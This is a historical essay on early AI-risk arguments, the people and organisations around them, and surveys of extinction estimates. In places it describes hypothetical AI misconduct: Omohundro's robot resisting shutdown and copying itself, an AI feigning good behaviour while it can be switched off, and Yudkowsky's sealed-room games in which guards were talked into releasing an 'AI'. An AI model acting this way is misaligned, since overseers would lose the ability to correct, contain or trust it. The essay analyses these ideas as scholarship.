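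Critics reply that engineers don't pick minds at random. They modify existing designs, test them, and keep what works. The critics are right, so the vast range of possible minds can't by itself make a bad outcome probable. Yudkowsky's better argument is that if engineers keep whatever makes a system more capable, without understanding why it works, there is no particular reason for the system to end up with humane goals.

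### Why intelligence doesn't fix goals

Intelligence corrects mistakes about facts. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined people building an AI before anyone had invented the telescope. They would believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, but the AI could discover the truth if they had taught it to reason well from evidence. No observation would correct a goal in the same way. A machine that wants paperclips can count them to find out how many there are, but the count cannot show it that it ought to want something else.

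This is why Yudkowsky told programmers to specify ends and leave the means to the AI. In the 2001 treatise he invented a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both really want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller should aim for that and find out which side is safer. The 2008 chapter uses the example of communism, which many intelligent people in the nineteenth century thought would make everyone happier. If they had programmed an AI to establish it, the AI would have gone on doing so however unhappy everyone became.

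On his website, Yudkowsky argues that a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep its goals, because it will judge each possible change by the goals it has now. He uses Gandhi as an example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Similarly, a paperclip maker would refuse a change that made it love humanity, since that would lead to fewer paperclips.

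The thought experiment applies best to a mind with one clear goal and precise control over its own workings. People have neither, and they change their values, sometimes on purpose. An AI might be more like people than like Yudkowsky's idealized mind.

Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths have a more basic objection. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain like anyone else, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Most people feel that he is irrational, not just unusual. If some goals are irrational, a perfectly rational mind would give them up, and filling the universe with paperclips seems like such a goal. But the danger comes from a machine's skill at predicting and planning. The objection offers safety only if a machine can't have that skill without also responding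 to reasons of Parfit's kind, and nobody has shown this.

Yudkowsky later set out his premises for the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", found the other statements under that heading full of jargon, and assumed they all meant about the same thing, though they differ somewhat. One, which researchers now call the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any simple goal. Another is that a mind can see what is right without feeling any motive to do it. Someone could accept the second claim and still doubt the orthogonality thesis, for example because they think the process that makes a mind intelligent will also limit its goals.

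### Why most goals call for survival and resources

Omohundro gave the most systematic treatment of this step in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The second paper opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special precautions, even this seemingly harmless machine would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

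He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless something counteracts them. A sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, choose rationally, preserve its goals, avoid fooling itself about whether it had achieved them, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

The robot can have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources without fearing death or loving power. Suppose it scores a point for each game it wins and expects to win 1,000 more. A 1 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tomorrow then lowers its expected score by 10 points, so it gains by disabling the plug if doing so means giving up fewer than 10 wins. More computers would let it carry out every plan it could before, plus some new ones, so its best available plan can't get worse and will usually get better.

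Omohundro allowed that a system might have reason to change its goals in exceptional cases. Storing them might take up too much memory, or the system might bargain better if it became an agent that always takes revenge.

The argument assumes that an advanced AI will act as if it were maximising something. Omohundro supported this assumption with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Jose, San Jose to San Francisco, and San Francisco to Berkeley could spend all his money on taxis and never settle anywhere. An AI that can inspect itself should notice this kind of waste and revise its preferences until they are consistent.

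A reader called Roko disputed this assumption in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about optimisation. He described a simple program that switches between two states, A and B, forever. No ranking of the states explains its behaviour, because it always leaves whichever one it is supposed to prefer. Another reader replied that the program might be maximising the value of a history in which A and B alternate. Roko answered that if goals can be about whole histories, then anything an agent could do maximises something.

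I think his reply can be taken further.

Consistency alone doesn't produce Omohundro's drives. A machine that never moves is consistently maximising the value of never moving, but it has no reason to acquire more resources. The drives follow only if the goal concerns the state of the world, more resources always help achieve it, and the machine never decides that it has done enough. Winning chess games and making paperclips meet these conditions, but answering one question and then stopping may not.

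Bostrom later argued that modest goals might not be safe either. A machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep building equipment to check. But this is a problem only if the machine will use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain, and engineers might avoid building such a machine. Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, made a related point in 2012 when he asked why AI could not remain a tool.

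### Why people might not be able to stop it

The 2001 treatise forbids any safety measure that depends on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such measures fail as the AI improves. It also assumes, to be conservative, that an AI cannot be confined by force. The 2008 chapter goes further and recommends assuming that the AI has absolute power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is flawed even if the AI never becomes that powerful.

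This is sensible advice for designers, just as it is sensible to build a bridge for heavier lorries than it will ever carry, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have such power. Whether it would depends largely on how quickly it could improve, which Yudkowsky and Hanson were still disputing in 2008.

Yudkowsky tested one way of containing an AI, which is to seal it in a room and let it communicate only by text. In 2002 he played the AI in two typed conversations with people who were sure that nothing could persuade them to let it out. Both let him out. He then played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the people who let him out. The games are some evidence that people make unreliable guards, but little evidence of what a superintelligence could do once it was free.

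### Giving a machine the right goal

If the argument is sound, the outcome depends on the AI's goal. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguishes two ways programmers can get that goal wrong. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it was a bad thing to build, such as an AI that establishes communism. In a technical failure, the system doesn't do what they think it does.

His example of a technical failure is a story, probably a legend, about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks by showing it photographs of woods with and without tanks. It classifies even new photographs perfectly, but fails when the army tries it. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

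Yudkowsky thought goals could go wrong in the same way. He used this argument against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human does, and that no human would be fooled by a microscopic smiley.

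Hibbard and Yudkowsky were addressing different questions. Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell a picture from a happy person. But its makers would have set its goal earlier, by training a much weaker system on a limited set of examples. If that system had learned to value something that happy people and smiley faces share, the later superintelligence would understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it. Yudkowsky, however, had no evidence that a learning system would settle on a goal so far from what its teachers meant. His smiley face example shows that a bad goal can fit the training examples, but it doesn't show that training would usually produce one.

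Yudkowsky had been more hopeful in 2001. He imagined a sceptic objecting that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would turn the Solar System into a computer and kill everyone. He argued that the objection works only because everyone who hears it knows that this would be unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood what those listeners understand, he thought, they might not need to compromise on its design.

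### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what a Friendly AI should aim at. He divided the task into three problems. Programmers have to keep the AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choose something nice for it to do, and specify that goal in a way that doesn't accidentally wipe out the human species. He thought specifying the goal was the hard part. The essay is about choosing it, which he considered a distraction because it was easier and much more fun to argue about.

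"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) gives the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and proposes that a Friendly AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

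The AI would proceed roughly like this:

1. It builds a model of each person's mind and works out what that person would want under these conditions, including how people would influence one another as they grew.
2. It estimates how far to trust each result. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
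3. It looks for wishes that agree. This isn't a majority vote, because a strong and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent.
4. It acts on the agreement, but needs much less of it to prevent something than to bring something about.
5. If the results are too chaotic, it doesn't guess. It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

The procedure can also replace itself if people would want a different one. It takes account of what people want to want. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

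The distinction between preventing and promoting is meant to protect people from their own wiser selves. If humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in his proposal, calling spread, muddle and distance ad hoc concepts that he expected to replace. He joked that the essay should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and according to an update the insight took two days. The AI does "something complicated", which the essay doesn't specify, to get from a scan of Fred's brain to a description of his volition. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a process an extrapolation doesn't make it one, since you could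 give the same name to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. He also thought that predicting how people would change one another was probably intractable, and that humanity's wishes might turn out too chaotic to use at all.

Yudkowsky also acknowledged a moral danger in claiming to know what people really want, a claim that rightly makes politicians suspect. He thought that a human helper should do only what the other person would readily agree to. He made an exception for a superintelligence, because a genie that politely warns someone and then grants a fatal wish has still killed that person. But this exception gives the AI the same authority that he would deny to a politician, and people would have to trust the AI before they could check its results.

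The essay also leaves a circularity unresolved. What Fred would want as a better person depends on which of his wishes count as wishes to be better. Yudkowsky leaves this to Fred's volition as well, but the AI needs some starting point to work that out, and different starting points might lead to different answers. The proposal's main attraction is that no programmer can impose a favourite morality on everyone else. It also keeps part of what Yudkowsky believed in 1997, since the superintelligence still finds answers that people can't find for themselves, though it now looks for them in human minds instead of pure logic.

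### Whether to solve safety first

The essay could help only someone who had already solved the harder problems, which Yudkowsky wanted to solve before anyone built a powerful AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future.

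Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness cannot be added to a finished AI, because doing the right thing is the purpose of the whole system. He said that he had already worked out some basic problems that looked to him like automatic killers, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. Another reader, Carl Shulman, granted that it can make sense to cut back on precautions to beat someone more reckless, but warned that people use this reasoning in a biased way.

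An invented example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a careful project has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome. Hurrying raises its chance of finishing first to 50 per cent, but lowers the chance of a good outcome if it does to 50 per cent. If a rival's AI would turn out well 10 per cent of the time, hurrying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 26 to 30 per cent. If the rival's figure is 30 per cent, hurrying lowers the overall chance from 42 to 40 per cent. The decision therefore depends on how likely a rival's AI is to turn out well, which every project has a motive to underestimate.

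### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, made the fullest objection from inside the movement. He had warmly endorsed the 2001 treatise and later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published the blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, will very probably end the human race.

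Goertzel accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but he saw no reason to expect engineers to build anything like that. He expected them to build AIs that resembled people in some ways, and to teach them among people. He also rejected the idea that human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. Values have changed greatly over the centuries and still differ between cultures, and he thought they had proved fairly robust. He complained that he had asked for a careful statement of the institute's argument and never found one.

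He agreed that the ethics of AI was a very important problem but doubted that theory alone could solve it. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, and to develop a theory by studying how they behaved.

His complaint about the missing argument was fair, because readers had to assemble it from Omohundro's papers, Yudkowsky's chapter and hundreds of blog posts. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did not appear until 2014. His point about random minds also succeeds against the weakest version of the first step.

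Yudkowsky had already replied on fragile values in a 2009 post, *Value is Fragile*. Human cultures differ, but their members share nearly all of their psychology. If an AI had every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated over and over. Past changes in human values are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a whole component were missing. But it isn't clear that an AI that learned from people would lack one.

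Others defended the institute by questioning the plan to study AI toddlers. They argued that a small program that was good at improving itself might go from harmless to superintelligent without spending long at a stage where anyone could study it. Bostrom raised a separate problem in *Superintelligence*, which was that an AI with bad goals, if clever enough to understand its situation, would behave well while people could still switch it off. Researchers would then see good test results whether or not the AI was safe. This is a serious problem for tests of very capable systems, but it gives less reason to ignore tests of weak ones, which can't yet plan a deception. Goertzel could add that no one has proved human minds safe either, yet most turn out tolerably friendly.

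### What language models have learned

Developers have since taken something close to Goertzel's route, though their systems learned mostly from text rather than by growing up among people. A large language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which teaches it a great deal about what people value. The early writers did not foresee this and thought programmers would have to define human values or find a procedure for working them out. By 2025, without any programmer having defined harm for it, an ordinary chatbot could explain why nobody should turn the Solar System into a computer to solve a mathematical problem.

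This provides much of the understanding that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2001, and it makes the smiley-face mistake look less likely. But as Bostrom pointed out in 1998, a mind can recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, raise this worry in the episode of The Last Invention. Engineers can't read a model's goals from its inner workings, and models sometimes do things that nobody intended. Both want a worldwide halt to the race to build superintelligence.

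There is now some experimental evidence on how well training shapes models' behaviour. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but not on separate audits.

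The last result resembles the story of the tanks, since the model learned something that worked on the examples and not much further. The results for advice and stories are more encouraging, and are the kind of thing Goertzel hoped people would learn from studying real systems. Even so, this kind of training might change a model's behaviour only in situations close to those it covers. Such a model may not have a single goal for Omohundro's argument to apply to, but its makers can't assume it will behave well in a situation they haven't tried.

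## Organisations, donors and members' beliefs around 2007

In 2007 the people who feared or looked forward to superintelligence ran a handful of small organisations, mostly in California and Oxford. They sat on the boards of one another's organisations, spoke at one another's conferences and asked the same donors for money. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, was the best known.

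### The Singularity Institute

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Tyler Emerson as executive director from 2004 to 2009. Under Emerson, the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started an annual conference and gained the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook. Yudkowsky was its research fellow and Goertzel its director of research, and Kurzweil joined the board in 2007. The three disagreed about the danger from AI. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, and Goertzel later publicly attacked the institute's central argument.

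A LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate examined the institute's tax filings and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). Most of the institute's donations in 2007 came from three people: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The reader had expected small gifts from many enthusiasts and admitted being badly wrong.

The sums were small even for a charity, and remained so after several years of growth. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute listed four full-time employees, who together earned about $226,000 a year, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month.

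On 10 May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a $400,000 fundraising challenge backed by Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a pledge, evidently Thiel's, of $200,000 to match other donations, plus $50,000 if donors met half the target in 45 days. The filings show only $125,000 from him that year, so either the challenge fell short or he paid some of the money later.

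In 2000 Yudkowsky had said that the institute existed to build a superintelligence. By August 2007 its stated goals were more modest. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, listed research on safe self-improving AI, public understanding of what such AI would mean, and the education of students who might work on it. The main achievements that *SIAI* lists for the year are a conference, a blog, a series of interviews and an introductory video, none of which is a piece of AI. This fits Yudkowsky's account that he realised in late 2002 that he didn't know how to build a Friendly AI. The institute also had so little money that it could afford to persuade people but not yet to build an AI.

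### The Singularity Summits

The institute held the first Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel at Stanford University in May 2006. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler and More, but also Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed re-engineering human beings, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The San Francisco Chronicle called the summit a coming-out party for transhumanism. Hofstadter said the idea of a Singularity seemed wild but raised "a gigantic, swirling cloud of profound and vital questions". Emerson quoted the remark in the press release for the next summit.

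The Singularity Summit 2007 took place on 8 and 9 September at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Omohundro (2007), one of the institute's advisers, estimated in *The Singularity Summit 2007* that about 1,000 people came, including staff from over 40 media outlets. Ronald Bailey, who covered the event for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, put the number at about 600. According to the tax filings, the summit cost $101,577. Tickets were $50, so even if everyone paid, they covered no more than half of the cost, and the institute spent the rest on publicity for its cause.

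Thiel was master of ceremonies. He said that people had misused the term "AI" and that many predictions had disappointed, but that anyone who thought nothing important was happening was "living in a fantasy". The other speakers included Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who had founded iRobot, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Their presence made the institute more respectable, though neither of them worked on the problem it worked on.

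In his talk, Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people had been calling "the Singularity". *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) summarises them as Vinge's unforeseeable future, Good's intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil's forecast that exponential progress in information technology would bring the Singularity before 2050. Yudkowsky said that none of the three implies or requires the others, but that they support one another. The claim of mutual support is questionable, since Kurzweil's detailed forecasts of life after the Singularity are hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that nobody can make such forecasts.

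Norvig doubted that progress in general was speeding up. World output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and life expectancy had not accelerated either. Kurzweil, who appeared by video link, replied that he was talking mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, while a new iMac cost $1,149 and could do far more. This is a fair point about computers, but it doesn't answer Norvig's point about life expectancy.

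Several speakers wanted to raise an AI like a child. Sam Adams of IBM had worked on a program meant to learn like a three-year-old, and Goertzel planned to release virtual babies and pets into the online world Second Life, where users would teach them. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought human-level machines would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. He asked the audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working day and night on ageing. Omohundro presented his argument about AI drives and hoped that developers could teach AIs love and compassion.

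The audience had come to hear about the Singularity, and heard the institute's argument as one opinion among many. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, suggested giving AIs a conscience instead of fixed rules, and publishing their source code so that outsiders could inspect it. He quoted Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, corporations, and have survived. James Hughes, an American sociologist, suggested that if AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own it. Bailey objected that governments had killed most of the people who died by violence in the twentieth century, and that nobody could permanently stop others from building AI in secret. He concluded that readers should hope the institute built a friendly AI first, which was Yudkowsky's old argument for haste with the added condition that the AI be friendly.

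The third Summit, in San Jose in October 2008, drew speakers from further outside the movement. Vinge and Kurzweil shared the programme with Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, and John Horgan, a science writer who thought the Singularity was a fantasy.

### Oxford, the Lifeboat Foundation and the internet

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, as part of a new school funded by the computing author James Martin. Its few researchers included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who had been active among transhumanists since the 1990s. They studied human enhancement, errors in reasoning and threats to civilisation. The Singularity Institute aimed to build an intelligent machine, whereas Bostrom wanted a place where academics could work on such questions without harming their careers. The Oxford affiliation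 also meant that politicians and physicists could attend a conference there without appearing to join a movement.

In September 2007 the Danish Council on Ethics (2007) described the World Transhumanist Association, based in Connecticut, as transhumanists' main platform. Bostrom was still its chairman, and Hughes was its executive director. The two had also founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a group of mostly left-wing intellectuals who wanted governments to make new technologies safe and available to everyone.

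The Lifeboat Foundation dealt only with disasters. Its founder, Eric Klien, had earlier tried to create a libertarian country on a floating platform. The foundation proposed a "shield" against each major danger, and a refuge in space in case the shields failed. One of its papers, by Michael Vassar and Robert Freitas, sketched defences against self-copying nanomachines. Drexler had called for such defences, though Joy had distrusted them. Vassar later became president of the Singularity Institute. Lifeboat listed hundreds of eminent advisers but spent only about $50,000 a year, so it could do little more than publish proposals.

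Most of the arguing took place online. Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 took its name from his scale of how much of the future a person can contemplate calmly. Level zero is the technology people already use, and level four is the Singularity. According to a passage that *SIAI* quotes, listeners are enthusiastic about ideas one level above their own and frightened by ideas three levels above, while ideas four levels above "can get you burned at the stake". The list was therefore for people who no longer needed convincing. His games in which a player tries to talk their way out of a sealed room grew out of an argument on the list in 2002.

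The blog Overcoming Bias had a much wider readership. Hanson, an economist, started it in November 2006, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it. It was about the systematic mistakes people make when they reason, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers. Yudkowsky posted almost every day, which took up much of the Singularity Institute's research time. He often wrote about probability or psychology without mentioning AI, because he had come to think that people needed to reason better before they could judge his arguments about it. In other posts he described his change of mind.

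Thiel's donations linked some of these groups. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million, many times what he gave the Singularity Institute, to the Methuselah Foundation, which funded anti-ageing research. The two organisations also shared volunteers and other large donors. Fight Aging! joked that a visitor to a strategy meeting would have to count heads to tell which of them was holding it. In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to hear from eight groups, including the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and the renamed World Transhumanist Association. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reported that he offered to match gifts of up to $1,000 per guest to each group. With about 200 guests, that could have cost him $1.6 million.

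### What the World Transhumanist Association's members believed

The donors' politics were not typical of the members'. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes 2012) discusses Hughes's 2007 survey of the association's members, who then numbered about 5,000. Left-wing respondents outnumbered libertarians and conservatives together by two to one, and 16 per cent chose the label "technoprogressive", Hughes's name for his own position. Thiel, whom Hughes calls the Singularity Institute's principal backer, was a libertarian.

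Hughes writes that his surveys of 2003 and 2005 gave the same two-to-one ratio. But he had earlier published the answers for each political label in *Politics of the WTA*, a message to the Extropians' list (Hughes, 2006). In 2005, 38 per cent were on the left and 24 per cent were libertarians or conservatives, a ratio of about three to two. The ratio reaches two to one only without the 7 per cent who called themselves European liberals, whom Hughes had at that time counted among the libertarians. About one member in eight had no politics.

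Two-thirds of the respondents in 2007 were atheists, agnostics or other nontheists. Another third reported some religion or spirituality, including 8 per cent who were Christians and 4 per cent who were Buddhists. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention.

Jesse Reynolds, who worked for an organisation critical of human genetic engineering, discussed the survey in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). He reported that 90 per cent of respondents were men and that almost a third agreed that new technologies would "cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to do widespread harm. Only 46 per cent thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and Reynolds inferred that most members foresaw serious conflict.

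People who ticked "cataclysmic" may not have expected a disaster. The word can also mean sudden and violent, like a flood, and someone who expected death and poverty to end within a few years might well have ticked it. People who didn't agree that coexistence was possible may have been unsure, rather than convinced it was impossible.

A later survey shows that agreeing with the statement is only a loose sign of belief in the Singularity. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, asked readers of his institute's website about nearly the same statement, with the date moved to 2050. Agreement was 52 per cent among those who supported Singularitarianism and 31 per cent among those who didn't. The 2007 figure of nearly a third therefore doesn't measure how many people were Singularitarians, still less how many feared extinction.

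The survey figure may not be close to the share of members who expected the cataclysm, because people chose whether to answer. *H+ and Religion* (Hughes 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members replied to the surveys of 2004 and 2005, 45 per cent of them in the United States. Suppose that 1,100 of the 5,000 members replied in 2007 as well, and that 350 of them expected the cataclysm. The true share could then be anywhere from 7 per cent, if no other member expected it, to 85 per cent, if all the others did. It was surely nearer the middle of that range, but a larger sample would not show where, as long as the people who answer differ from those who don't. The figure of 90 per cent men is open to the same doubt, although it is so high that a large male majority is hard to explain away.

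### The Oxford survey of 2008

The member survey did not ask how likely extinction was. Sandberg and Bostrom put that question to participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute organised it in the year that Bostrom and Ćirković published their book on the same subject. Participants gave their best guess of the chance that each kind of disaster would happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers:

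| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
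| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The row for AI is unlike the others. The median estimates of the chance of killing a billion people were the same for AI and a natural pandemic, but the median for extinction was a hundred times lower for the pandemic. Participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, as the argument about goals and resources implies. Medians for separate questions can't establish how any one person reasoned, but the pattern suggests that people outside the Singularity Institute had encountered the argument.

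AI had also risen in the ranking. Bostrom listed it two places below nuclear war in 2002, but in 2008 participants at the conference ranked it level with nanotechnological weapons and well above nuclear war.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. People who considered human extinction a silly subject were unlikely to spend four days in Oxford discussing it, so the 19 per cent estimate is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed. The conference and the questionnaire may also have raised the estimates. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and the participants had been listening to examples. People also tend to give a danger a higher total probability when it is divided into parts, as it was in the questionnaire.

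Another problem is that Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have come from people who meant zero. Suppose 50 people gave a figure for AI and another 20 left the space blank because they thought the chance was zero. The median of all 70 would fall at about the 30th percentile of the 50 written answers, which could be far below 5 per cent. The report includes a plot of the individual answers, but not the number of participants or the number of blanks for each question.

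The survey can still support the narrower claim that in 2008 most of several dozen people who had thought about these dangers, or at least cared enough to attend, did not consider the chance of extinction by AI negligible. Their ranking of the dangers is probably more trustworthy than the percentages, because general pessimism would raise all the figures together. But the ranking doesn't correct for the many attendees who came specifically because of AI or nanotechnology.

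Far more AI researchers have since answered similar questions. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within a hundred years.

The match with the 5 per cent from Oxford is partly luck. The newer question covers more outcomes and a slightly longer period, and people tend to answer 5 per cent when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about. Wording also affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about disasters caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. By 2023 such answers were coming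 from people who build the technology, rather than from a conference about catastrophes as in 2008, though those who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to argue with one another for months. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' record may not carry over to AI. They had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. The organisers also asked for separate estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons and from pathogens, but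 not from nanotechnological weapons, which the people at Oxford had feared as much as AI.

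## The debate over how fast superintelligence would arrive, 2005 to 2008

People who agreed that superintelligence was coming could still disagree about how quickly, and much of their fear depended on the speed. If a machine took thirty years to go from human ability to far beyond it, people could study it, argue about it and correct their mistakes. A weekend would be too short for that, so whoever wrote the machine's goals would need to have got them right beforehand.

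### Three schools

Yudkowsky published the three ideas from his 2007 Summit talk the same month in a short blog post, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He now called them schools of thought, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim that goes further:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive | Kurzweil |
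| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other, and the process races to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

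Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another, as he had said at the Summit, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone expects superhuman AI long before 2099, but predicts that year's computers by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, because by then research will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky disliked seeing the three schools mashed into "Singularity paste", and he disliked even more the newspaper readers who missed all three and dismissed the subject as "geek religion".

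The strong event horizon claim is the least convincing of the three, and Vinge partly retreated from it in 1998. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that you have to play at its level to know where it will move. But almost anyone who played Deep Blue could have predicted that they would lose. The claim that an intelligence explosion would be fast is the same kind of prediction.

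### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

Kurzweil argued that technological progress speeds up because people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns, and set it out in a 2001 essay and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and wired them by hand, but their successors could work faster because they had computers to help them.

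Progress in any single technology slows as it nears its limits, but Kurzweil argued that people then switch to another. He traced computing through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The computing power a dollar could buy had grown exponentially throughout, and the growth rate had also risen. Moore's law described only the last of these technologies, so he expected the trend to continue after Moore's law ended.

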